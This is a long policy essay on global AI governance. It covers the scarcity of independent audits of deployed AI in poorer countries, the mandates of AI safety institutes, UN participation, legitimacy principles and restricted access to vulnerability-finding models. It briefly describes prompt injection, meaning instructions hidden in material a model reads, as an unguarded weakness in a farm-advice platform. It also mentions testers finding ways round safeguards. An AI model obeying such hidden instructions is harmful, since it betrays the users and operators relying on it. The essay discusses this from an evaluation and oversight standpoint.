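In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) tried to measure how often independent auditors examine AI systems already in use in poorer countries. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

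Their own organisation, Eticas, did several of the audits. One examined a model that a Latin American government uses to find children at risk. The model uses 280 pieces of information about each child and family to predict whether the child will enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. Its developers chose this event because it was the easiest to predict, although many abused children never enter such a programme.

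The reported performance score of 0.94 out of 1 measures how well the model ranks children by risk, but a caseworker could easily mistake it for 94% accuracy. Separation affects about 3 children in 1,000, and the system flags the 5% with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, including about 220 of the roughly 300 who would be separated, and miss the other 80. More than 95% of the flagged children would never be separated, though some of them might still need help.

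The auditors also found that Indigenous children received higher risk scores than other children, although the developers had deliberately left out Indigenous status. The model scores children aged 16 and 17, who were absent from its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

Other cases suggest that this one was not isolated. Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals, warns staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were correct 68% of the time for men and 39% for women. In Buenos Aires, court-appointed experts found that users of a facial recognition system for catching fugitives had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match citizens' records,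 but could not get access.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the new AI safety institutes monitor only the safety of frontier models, particularly biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference, and have no mandate to examine systems in use. They conclude that the most consequential gap in accountability lies outside the mandate of every institution that the recent wave of AI governance has created.

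This is slightly too sweeping. The institutes' joint exercises also covered privacy and fraud, and Kenya's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox to supervise new AI applications. But the exercises used artificial tasks, and a sandbox usually covers firms that apply to join it, so neither would have examined the child-welfare model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard generalise without comparing the institutes' mandates one by one, though their claim mostly fits the institutes' known work.

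They wrongly call the International AI Safety Report the institute network's first report, and treat its lack of plans for evaluation in poorer countries as a sign of the network's priorities. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the report in November 2023, a year before the network existed. They also describe the 2025 edition and two later updates, although a new edition appeared on 3 February 2026. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), over 100 independent experts wrote the new edition, with an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries. The report's omissions may reveal something about the interests of those experts and governments, but not about what the institutes may do.

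The error doesn't affect the count of audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a financial interest in the matter, because Eticas would presumably get some of the work if funders paid for more audits, but that doesn't affect the count either. Anyone who doubts the count can refute it by finding audits that were left out.

### Whose world is ending?

Some critics object to the idea of existential risk itself. Philosophers usually define an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2020, the scholars Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury criticised Western visions of the end of the world for placing it in the future, even though colonised peoples have already lived through the end of their own worlds. They also objected that talk of "humanity" hides whose future counts.

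Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student, made a related argument at an online event recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). He asked, "Safety for whom? Safety from what? Safety where?" and compared the AI safety movement to a religion whose followers fear digital gods while the sea rises around Pacific islands. He wanted safety to mean controlling present damage, including the water and electricity that data centres consume, though he didn't deny that the movement's goals were important.

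The historical claim is correct. Disease, killing and dispossession destroyed entire societies in the Americas and Australia, and many survivors lost their land, laws and languages. But that history is a reason to take catastrophe more seriously. Kereopa-Yorke himself said that Indigenous peoples know what it is like to live on one technological plane and then be exposed to a radically different one. People who worry about advanced AI fear a similar encounter, with all of humanity on the weaker side.

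The objection to "humanity" is harder to answer. Suppose a disaster killed everyone in Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 people. Humanity would survive, so the disaster would not be existential by the usual definition, even though a people and its way of life had been lost. Someone who ranked disasters only by their effect on the species' survival would treat the loss of Tuvalu as no worse than 10,000 deaths spread around the world.

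However, most catastrophic-risk institutions don't rely on this definition. The deaths in Tuvalu would far exceed the threshold of 50 in California's law and also meet the companies' threshold of thousands. The objection therefore applies more to the philosophy that inspired some of these institutions than to their rules. It still partly applies to the companies, because a people of a few hundred could disappear without reaching their thresholds.

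In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. If they are right, it makes sense to check for assumptions about whose lives matter, for example in decisions about which deaths a threshold should count. But we can't learn from the history of an idea whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen. Testers can find that out whatever the motives of the people who first proposed the test.

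Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, makes the more practical complaint that safety discussions concentrate on speculative existential risks and minimise present harms. Attention is limited, so one could crowd out the other, but spending on frontier testing probably doesn't prevent audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the new institutes' average budget at $10 million, or about $110 million for the eleven network members they count. They estimate that development and philanthropic funders spend between $350 million and $600 million a year on AI in poorer countries. A small part of that would pay for many audits without cutting the institutes' budgets.

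### Reasons to keep the mandate narrow

Defenders of a narrow mandate can argue that specialised bodies do better work. Testing a frontier model for catastrophic risk requires knowledge of virology or software exploits, and skill in drawing out abilities that the model doesn't readily show. Auditing a child-welfare model requires access to government records, some knowledge of family law and an idea of what caseworkers do when they receive an alert. The average institute has a few dozen staff. An institute that audited one system a month would need almost 20 years to get through the 234 known algorithms in Latin America's public sector.

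A body with both jobs might also gradually neglect catastrophe. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) observe that near-term harms have identifiable victims and generate political pressure, whereas long-term risks are diffuse and uncertain. When testers prevent an epidemic, there are no victims to press for more testing, so ministers who had to cut a combined budget would probably protect the part that handles complaints about everyday harms.

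The two jobs also call for different methods. A government can often learn from everyday harms as they occur. It can restore a family's benefits, compensate them and correct the software, although it can't bring back a patient who died because of a mistranslation. With an engineered pandemic, the first mistake might kill millions, so testers have to look for the danger before a model is released. They currently depend on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and a developer might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model to a body that also investigated its customers.

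It makes sense for an institution to specialise in catastrophic risks only if others deal with everyday harms. Defenders of specialisation reply that other regulators exist. The United Nations panel partly supports this, noting that discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions, that existing medical regulation covers diagnostic AI built for a specific task, and that researchers have derived a method for assessing effects on human rights from more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. Poorer countries have regulators and courts too. After an examination of the Buenos Aires facial recognition system, a court ruled it unconstitutional.

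But a law may go unenforced. New York City requires employers to publish annual bias audits of hiring software, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered have done so. If compliance is that low in New York, a ministry with far fewer inspectors will probably struggle too. The reply therefore identifies who should act but doesn't show that they do. It also raises a difficulty for giving the job to an existing institute abroad, because British testers have no authority over a welfare ministry in Nairobi, and critics of digital colonialism would object if they acquired it.

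Catastrophic risk concerns poorer countries too. If the UN panel is right that they are less able to cope with misuse, they have more to gain than rich countries from keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals. Jam Kraprayoon, another speaker at the Brookings event, expects frontier AI to make cybercriminals more effective in Southeast Asia, where scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. He wants regional experts to help design safety evaluations because they know how these networks operate. The institutes could bring in these experts within their present mandate.

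Finally, stretching the word "existential" loses a useful distinction. Orembo is right that losing a welfare payment can threaten someone's life. But if every life-threatening harm is existential, we no longer have a word for harms that nobody would survive. She could make the same point by calling deployment harms deadly, or by saying that together they can kill more people than a sudden disaster. Both claims could be tested against evidence, unlike a dispute about the word.

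The word "safety" causes similar confusion. Maia Levy Daniel, speaking about Latin America at the same event, said that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety", and that in the region it usually refers to minimising harm and protecting human rights. People who understand it that way will reasonably feel misled by an AI safety institute that ignores discrimination. The American institute and the international network have since dropped "safety" from their names, which makes the misunderstanding less likely but doesn't help people whom software discriminates against.

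### An African case for looking further ahead

Iluobe and Selvan disagree that African governments should deal with everyday risks first and leave frontier risks to others in the meantime. They distinguish proximate safety, which concerns the harms of existing systems, from structural safety, which concerns longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the erosion of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals contrary to human welfare. Structural safety only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk, because only some of these dangers would be sudden.

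Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. All 14 strategies strongly emphasised economic development. They rated attention to safety as high in only two strategies, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as low in six. When governments discussed risks, they mostly mentioned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism as a challenge. Structural risks received little attention in any of the documents.

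Iluobe and Selvan based the ratings on their own judgement and left out some documents because of language barriers. A strategy may also promise more than a ministry can deliver. Still, the pattern is almost the reverse of the one Orembo finds in international institutions. African governments at least mention everyday harms, but hardly anyone in them seems to be working on how frontier AI could affect their countries in ten years.

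Leaving catastrophic AI risk to other countries may be a reasonable choice. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity, and a government short of nurses could regard AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. But those are mainly everyday harms, so their reply doesn't answer a minister who wants to deal with such harms first and leave misaligned AI to the Americans.

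Their better argument is that early decisions are hard to reverse. A country that builds its hospitals and tax system around one foreign supplier will find it expensive to switch, and one that joins international discussions after others have agreed on the standards will have little influence on them. Zambia alone would probably make almost no difference to the outcome, as a minister could object. African countries that pool their efforts would probably make more of a difference, and each would spend less.

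Iluobe and Selvan conclude that proximate and structural safety are complementary. Widespread disinformation, for example, can weaken the democratic oversight that stops a company or government from using AI to concentrate power. Governments therefore have good reason to care about both, but it doesn't follow that one agency should handle both. Countries usually have separate bodies for clean water and vaccination, even though both prevent disease.

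### Widen the mandate, fund another body or change nothing

Critics who want institutes to take on everyday harms have their strongest case where the product in use is a frontier model. Eticas assessed a platform that uses language models to give agricultural advice to farmers in Kenya and India. Its developers had carefully checked its answers against reliable sources, but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Institutes already test models for this weakness. If they also tested widely used applications, they would follow the UN panel's advice and need few new skills. But this modest extension would not cover the child-welfare model or most of Orembo's examples.

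For those systems, funding another organisation makes more sense. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 countries can't each build their own. She wants African institutions to test imported frontier models and gather evidence of deployment harms. This would give the new institute the double mandate that defenders of specialisation warn against, though separate departments with protected budgets might reduce the problem.

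Galdon Clavell and Magaard would rather start with funding. They ask development banks, foundations and governments to make independent evaluation a condition of funding any AI system, and to write into the contract that the findings will be published. If funders set aside 2% of the annual $350 million to $600 million, that would provide $7 million to $12 million a year, about the average institute's budget. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also want people in the regions concerned to do the evaluating, which matters because a foreign funder that imposes conditions may look like another outsider writing the rules.

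Such a condition would be especially useful where frontier developers help provide everyday services. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition, but object that these services would depend on a single commercial model and be judged by Anthropic's own benchmarks. The company's safety framework covers whether that model could help someone build a weapon. Someone outside the company should separately assess whether it gives midwives good advice.

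Changing nothing is defensible if it means leaving the institutes' mandates alone in countries where other regulators do their jobs. It is much harder to defend in the countries Galdon Clavell and Magaard surveyed. The only audit of the child-welfare model went unpublished for six years, until they described it anonymously, and Eticas assumes the system is still scoring children.

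## Who writes the rules, and by what right do they affect everyone else?

Someone has to decide whether a testing institute's mandate should include auditing welfare software. A few governments and companies have made most such decisions for frontier AI. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at a UN Security Council session on AI. At the same session, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to developing countries being "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had too little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Her objection could be justified even if all of those standards were good, because it concerns who shapes them.

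### Counting who takes part

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN for its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share in none |
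|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A country counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the relevant document, and membership in the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

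The regional pattern is striking, but the count is weaker evidence about catastrophic-risk institutions than people often assume. The G7 has only seven members, so at most seven countries could have joined every initiative. Five of the initiatives concern AI in general, and only the Bletchley and Seoul summits contributed much to setting up today's frontier institutions. The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The advisory body also left three UN texts on AI out of its count: a UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions. But a country can endorse a document that others wrote, so the count may overstate how many countries had any influence.

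The figure is also now used more loosely. In July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that 118 countries "are not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions. Delegations from 163 countries attended that meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The 2024 count is no longer a good guide to which countries attend the discussions, though it may still be a fair guide to which ones draft the documents.

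The international network of testing institutes has a much narrower membership. Its ten members are nine countries and the European Union, which together cover 35 of the UN's 193 member states. Kenya is the only member from Africa and the only member that isn't rich. The network has no members from Latin America or South Asia, and China does not belong.

Members also have unequal influence. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, reported that the network's preliminary consensus on automated testing reflected many of the institute's efforts. It added that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is to be expected of a government agency, but it means that even a technical guide to testing may favour one country's preferences. Kenya, which took part in the joint tests of models, can object to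 such a guide, but Ghana and Peru cannot.

Two agreements of September 2026 had even fewer parties. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and these two oversee most of the developers that matter. But an incident could just as easily shut down hospitals in Indonesia, which has no seat in the dialogue and no part in choosing the auditors.

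### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The UN has tried to correct the imbalance. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its work. The panel's preliminary report described the unequal distribution of AI risks.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, selection depended on expertise in AI or a related field, with attention to discipline, region, gender and the inclusion of candidates from developing countries. No more than two members could share a nationality. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue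 a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

Eight of the panel's 40 members are African nationals, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population. But according to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, four of the eight hold posts at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Their work inside and outside Africa may help them understand both African conditions and frontier research. Still, a critic who wants the panel to include people who live with the consequences of AI in Africa would count fewer than eight. Google DeepMind and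 Meta also each have an employee on the panel. All members must disclose conflicts of interest.

The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. The two main scientific assessments of AI risk therefore share a leader. This should help them avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it makes each a less independent check on the other.

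### How rules travel without a treaty

No treaty sets safety rules for frontier models, and one is unlikely soon. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, regards binding global frameworks as essentially unachievable for now. In his view, that leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes the UN panel's similar finding that AI governance is largely voluntary and concentrated at company level.

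A company's safety framework applies wherever people use its product. When OpenAI decides how much help with biology is too much, it decides for users in Peru as well as in the United States, and for Peruvians who have never used the product but could catch a disease made with its help. Safety testing also affects people in other countries. Peruvians benefit, without paying for the test, when British testers find a way round a safeguard and the developer fixes it, and they share the danger when the testers miss one. The British institute and the developer work together voluntarily, but nobody asked for Peru's consent.

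Technical standards are a less visible way to set rules, and China has taken more interest in them than the West has. Stokel-Walker describes a standard for benchmarking frontier and other general-purpose models, which the telecommunications agency adopted in March 2025. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn it into a worldwide testing system. Standards are formally optional, but a ministry with no testers of its own may buy whatever is certified.

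Someone in Peru could see all this as a free service, and in part it is. The complaint is that Peruvians can't influence how strict the rule is or find out whether anyone considered them when writing it.

### Whose values does a model learn?

Developers also write codes of conduct for their models. OpenAI calls its code the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its code a constitution. These documents describe how a model should treat users, which requests it should refuse and how it should handle disputed questions. Developers then train their models to follow them. Businesses and users can adjust some of this behaviour within limits the developer sets, but the same code applies to users in Nigeria and the United States.

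Colonial rulers often replaced the moral beliefs of the people they governed with their own. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that developers do the same when they train a language model in one set of values as though it were correct everywhere. He calls the underlying attitude moral absolutism. His alternative draws on Hindu moral philosophy, which has a long tradition of argument between schools and a concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or duties that depend on a person's situation. He recommends three kinds of openness: models that others can inspect and modify, a process open to society, and room for kinds of knowledge that colonialism excluded.

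The critique is persuasive about many of the everyday answers models give. Families in Chennai and Copenhagen may reasonably differ on what a grown son owes his parents, and a model that always gives the Danish answer is not neutral between them. Anthropic's best-known experiment in public participation did not solve this problem, because the roughly 1,000 people who helped draft a constitution in 2023 were all Americans.

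The digital colonialism critique is much less persuasive about catastrophe. People in every tradition have reason to want a rule against helping to spread a deadly virus. Hindu ethics also recognises duties common to everyone, so a defender of the rule could accept most of Varshney's framework. Disagreement is more likely in ambiguous cases. A model may have to decide whether a user who asks about breaking into a government's computers is a criminal, a licensed tester or a dissident under surveillance, and people who trust their governments will judge that differently from people who don't.

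Varshney's first kind of openness lets a community download a model and change its values, but it also lets anyone remove the model's refusals. He could avoid much of this problem by letting communities adjust how a model discusses religion or family life while the developer keeps control of its safeguards against weapons. But the developer would then have to decide which values count as safeguards, which is the kind of decision he objects to.

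### Everyone affected, or only those bound?

The facts so far show that a few parties make rules that affect everyone. To conclude that they have no right to do so, a critic also needs a principle about who is owed a say.

The more generous candidate is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The UN advisory body relies on something like it when it calls for more voices in decisions about technology "that affects us". So do the civil society groups that denounced the emerging AI order as illegitimate before the Geneva meeting, according to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026).

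Taken literally, the principle demands far too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her decision deeply affects all four, but none is entitled to a vote on it. Robert Goodin, who is much more sympathetic to the principle, argued in 2007 that if it covers everyone a decision might affect, almost everybody should have a vote on almost everything. A change in American interest rates can cost people their jobs in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should therefore elect the American central bank.

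The bound principle is narrower and gives a say only to people who must obey a rule or face a penalty. Philosophers call it the all-subjected principle, and Nancy Fraser is among its defenders, though she understands being subject to a rule more broadly than being a citizen. On the strict version, California's frontier law raises no problem of legitimacy abroad. The developers it regulates and their neighbours can lobby or vote in California. A farmer in Malawi may suffer if the law is too weak, but she is owed no say in it because it gives her no duties.

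This reply is harder to accept when the risk is catastrophic. Unlike the rejected suitors, people who die in an engineered epidemic lose something they had a right to. They can't avoid the danger by refusing to use the product, and nobody can compensate them afterwards. Even someone who thinks most cross-border effects don't entitle foreigners to a say could make an exception for decisions that may kill them.

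A defender of the bound principle can answer that foreigners have a right to safety but not to a vote. If a factory upstream of a border poisons the river, the villagers downstream can demand that the poisoning stop, but it doesn't follow that they should help write the upstream country's factory code. Everybody agrees what counts as poisoning, so the analogy works less well when the harm is uncertain. No developer can release powerful models and reduce the chance of a catastrophe to zero, so somebody must decide what chance is small enough and how much benefit would justify it. If Californians decide this alone, they are deciding how much danger Malawians should accept for benefits that go mostly to others.

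California's law makes the farmer slightly safer than she would be without it. The developer endangers her by deciding to build and release the model, a decision that was subject to even less control before the law. The affected principle therefore counts more heavily against companies than against the governments that regulate them. It would be perverse to use it as a reason for California to repeal its law until Malawi agrees, but it does support a duty for legislatures to take foreigners into account when they set the level of protection.

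The principle also gives rich countries a claim on poorer ones. In Geneva, Brazil's delegate, Eugênio Garcia, said that developing countries should be "full co-participants" and not merely rule takers. He added that making different countries' rules compatible should not restrict a state's right to choose its own. These demands conflict when the risk is catastrophic, because a government that wants a say in other countries' rules can't consistently deny them a say in its own. If a Brazilian company released a model that could help people make pathogens, Americans would be affected too, and they would be owed a say over Brazil's rules by the same reasoning that gives Brazil a say over California's. The American delegate in New York also appealed to sovereignty when she opposed the UN panel.

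Critics don't always need the affected principle, because some rules bind people abroad. A company selling in the European Union must follow European law, wherever it is based. Anyone who opens an account with a chatbot accepts the developer's terms of use. A user who dislikes the terms can usually switch to a competitor, which weakens the complaint. A citizen can't do that if her government has built its benefits office around the model. The developer's code of conduct then works much more like a regulation, and neither she nor her ministry has much say in it. Restrictions on who may use a model are harder to classify, since they formally bind only the company but are directed at the people they exclude.

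Neither principle specifies what form a say should take. Philosophers often discuss votes, but a legislature could also publish its reasons, invite objections from foreign governments or warn them when something goes wrong. A person with a small stake in a decision may be owed only an explanation. If her life is at stake, she seems to be owed more than that, but a seat in California's legislature would be too much because almost none of its work affects her.

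### Three roles, and some leverage

In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, described what poorer countries could do if they had a say in AI governance. They could challenge arrangements that exclude them. They could contribute expertise in interpreting risks and how they apply locally, drawing on an understanding of whole systems and the history behind them. They could also offer other ways of governing, such as cooperation among poorer countries and shared control.

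All three roles were visible in 2026. The Congolese minister's speech was a challenge, as was the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which argued that a handful of large economies can't decide AI governance alone. Kenyan annotators supplied local expertise in the network's joint tests. The proposed African Union safety institute would be a different way of governing. Supplying local expertise is the easiest role for existing institutions to accept, because it improves their tests without reducing their authority.

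Png warns of a paradox of participation, in which institutions include people from poorer countries while the structures that harm them stay in place. Including them may even make those structures look more legitimate. An institute that invites Kenyan testers but never lets Kenya influence a threshold would be an example. The number of countries taking part is therefore poor evidence that they share authority. Such invitations can still be worthwhile, since a test that catches a dangerous answer protects people regardless of who set the threshold.

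Png is mostly concerned with what poorer countries should be able to do, while Abungu, Malonza and Adan examine what those countries have the power to do in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). They argue that India, Singapore and certain coalitions could be fairly consequential in governing catastrophic AI risk. Most research on the subject had concentrated on the United States, China and Europe, as if other countries could make little difference. Three of their four arguments are based on how developers build and use advanced models, and the fourth on the role such countries have played in making and using multilateral rules.

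A country that hosts data centres could attach safety conditions to the permits, and one with a market as large as India's could demand test results before its banks buy a model. Events since 2023 partly support the argument. Singapore led one of the network's joint exercises, and India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. The 117 votes for the UN panel also show that a large coalition can create an institution over American objections.

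But these successes concern meetings, tests and appointments. None changed a developer's decision to release a frontier model, or the American government's decision to withhold one. Singapore is also among the richest countries in the world, so its influence is little guide to Malawi's. A developer would hesitate to give up India's market but could leave Malawi's and lose almost nothing. Small, poor countries would have to bargain as a group, which works only if the members are willing to refuse a product that some of them badly want.

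### Should the experts decide?

One objection to giving more countries a say is that few know enough to use it. Costa Rica's science minister told a United Nations session in Geneva that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the automatic transcript of *Thematic discussion 3*. The minister also said that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%.

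She drew the opposite conclusion from these numbers, because countries with the most computing power also have more influence over which languages testers cover and whom others trust to certify a model as safe. If expertise is concentrated where the hardware is, deferring to experts means deferring to the countries that own the hardware. A member of the UN panel added that existing safeguards are rarely tested, and then usually by the companies that develop the systems. Those companies have the most knowledge and the most to gain from a favourable result.

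The reply is right about factual questions, such as whether a model can design a working pathogen. A vote of 193 governments would be a bad way to answer those. But virologists have no special authority on how many deaths should count as a catastrophe, or whether a loss that would ruin Kenya should count when it would barely affect Britain. Safety frameworks mix factual questions with moral ones. A company that sets its threshold at thousands of deaths has made a moral choice, and a health minister in Kampala is as qualified to dispute it as an engineer in San Francisco.

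The panel's recruitment also suggests that expertise is less concentrated than hardware. Applicants came from more than 140 countries, though an application doesn't prove competence. Expertise may be scarcest in the skills that frontier testing requires, such as drawing out a model's hidden abilities. Few people have those skills, and most of them work for developers or for the institutes of rich countries.

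### Is there time to ask everyone?

Speed is a better argument for small groups. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The Global Dialogue meets for only two days a year, and if a tester finds that a new model can attack power grids, discussion should not wait until the following summer.

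This justifies acting first in an emergency, but not setting the standing rules alone, because a threshold for cyber capability can stay in force for years and whoever writes it has months to consult. Governments already separate these two decisions in other fields. A legislature debates in advance what powers a health minister will have in an epidemic, the minister uses them without asking permission, and the legislature then reviews what the minister did. In frontier AI, the emergency powers exist, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June, but foreign governments have no comparable part in the debate beforehand or the review afterwards.

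The need for speed can also favour wider cooperation, because a small group may decide faster but is slower to warn countries outside it. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry pointed out in Geneva that countries have no shared system for reporting AI incidents. If a safety failure occurs in one country, regulators elsewhere may not hear of it before the same thing happens in theirs.

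One European official in Geneva cited aviation, where the same safety rules apply whether a plane takes off from Kabul or New York. The comparison supports uniform rules, which catastrophic AI risk probably needs, because a dangerous model released where rules are weakest can do harm everywhere. But nearly every state belongs to the organisation that sets aviation standards, so the comparison doesn't justify letting a few countries write the rules for AI.

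### Does the UN already give every state a voice?

Defenders of the present arrangement can also say that the complaint is out of date. The Geneva meeting drew over 3,000 participants and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN promised every government an equal seat. At the General Assembly in September, 128 delegations discussed AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

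The seat carries little power, however. The UN says that the panel can't set rules and that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Geneva co-chairs reported four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides that keep countries from benefiting, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation because nobody can govern AI alone. None of these limits frontier models or commits a state with frontier developers to consult anyone. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States had already opposed all multilateral AI governance at the Security Council in September 2025.

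China is open to a wider forum, while the United States objects to one. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese institutes and companies largely wrote, recommends a framework centred on the UN. But China also agreed to talk to the United States alone, so the two states with the most influence over frontier AI keep a channel that other countries can't enter.

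Even people offered an equal place in a discussion can find it hard to attend. A speaker from an Indian research centre told the Geneva session that he was standing in for a colleague, Geetha Raju, who couldn't get a visa at such short notice. One case proves little about the meeting as a whole, but a researcher who lives in Geneva doesn't face this problem, and organisers could reduce it simply by inviting people earlier.

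Giving every state an equal seat also does not give everyone affected a say. India, with 1.4 billion people, has one seat, the same as Tuvalu. A minister from an authoritarian state may speak mainly for those in power there. Civil society groups took part in Geneva, but Stokel-Walker notes that they have no place on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched that week. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. If more people should have a say because catastrophe threatens them, a forum of governments only partly gives them one.

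People given a larger say in AI rules might not use it to discuss catastrophe. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's AI strategy divides risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and threats to African values, with no separate category for catastrophe. People are still entitled to a say if they would use it to ask for something else, even though someone who cares only about preventing disaster might prefer to keep the group small for that reason. A government that can't yet test a model also has a sensible reason to put capacity first.

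Delegates did suggest some ways for states to use their seat to gain influence. Costa Rica wants states to agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, multilingual testing methods and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Incident reports would bring the most immediate benefit to states that can't test models. Those states could act on a warning without a laboratory, if the countries and companies that learn of a failure are willing to send it.

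## Do restrictions on powerful models protect poorer countries or shut them out?

A state that can't test frontier models still gains if somebody finds and fixes a flaw in its software before criminals exploit it. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such flaws, and a few companies and the American government decided who could use these models. Access to restricted models became a form of protection, so who received it shows how measures against catastrophe treated poorer countries in practice.

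### Who got access, and when

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company had used the model to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers would exploit such flaws, so it gave the model only to members of a new defensive scheme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

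The American order in June interrupted a gradual widening of access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic started Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations, mostly American |
| 2 June | Anthropic added about 150 organisations | About 200 organisations, with the new ones in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5, selected partners for Mythos 5 |
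| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models | Nobody |
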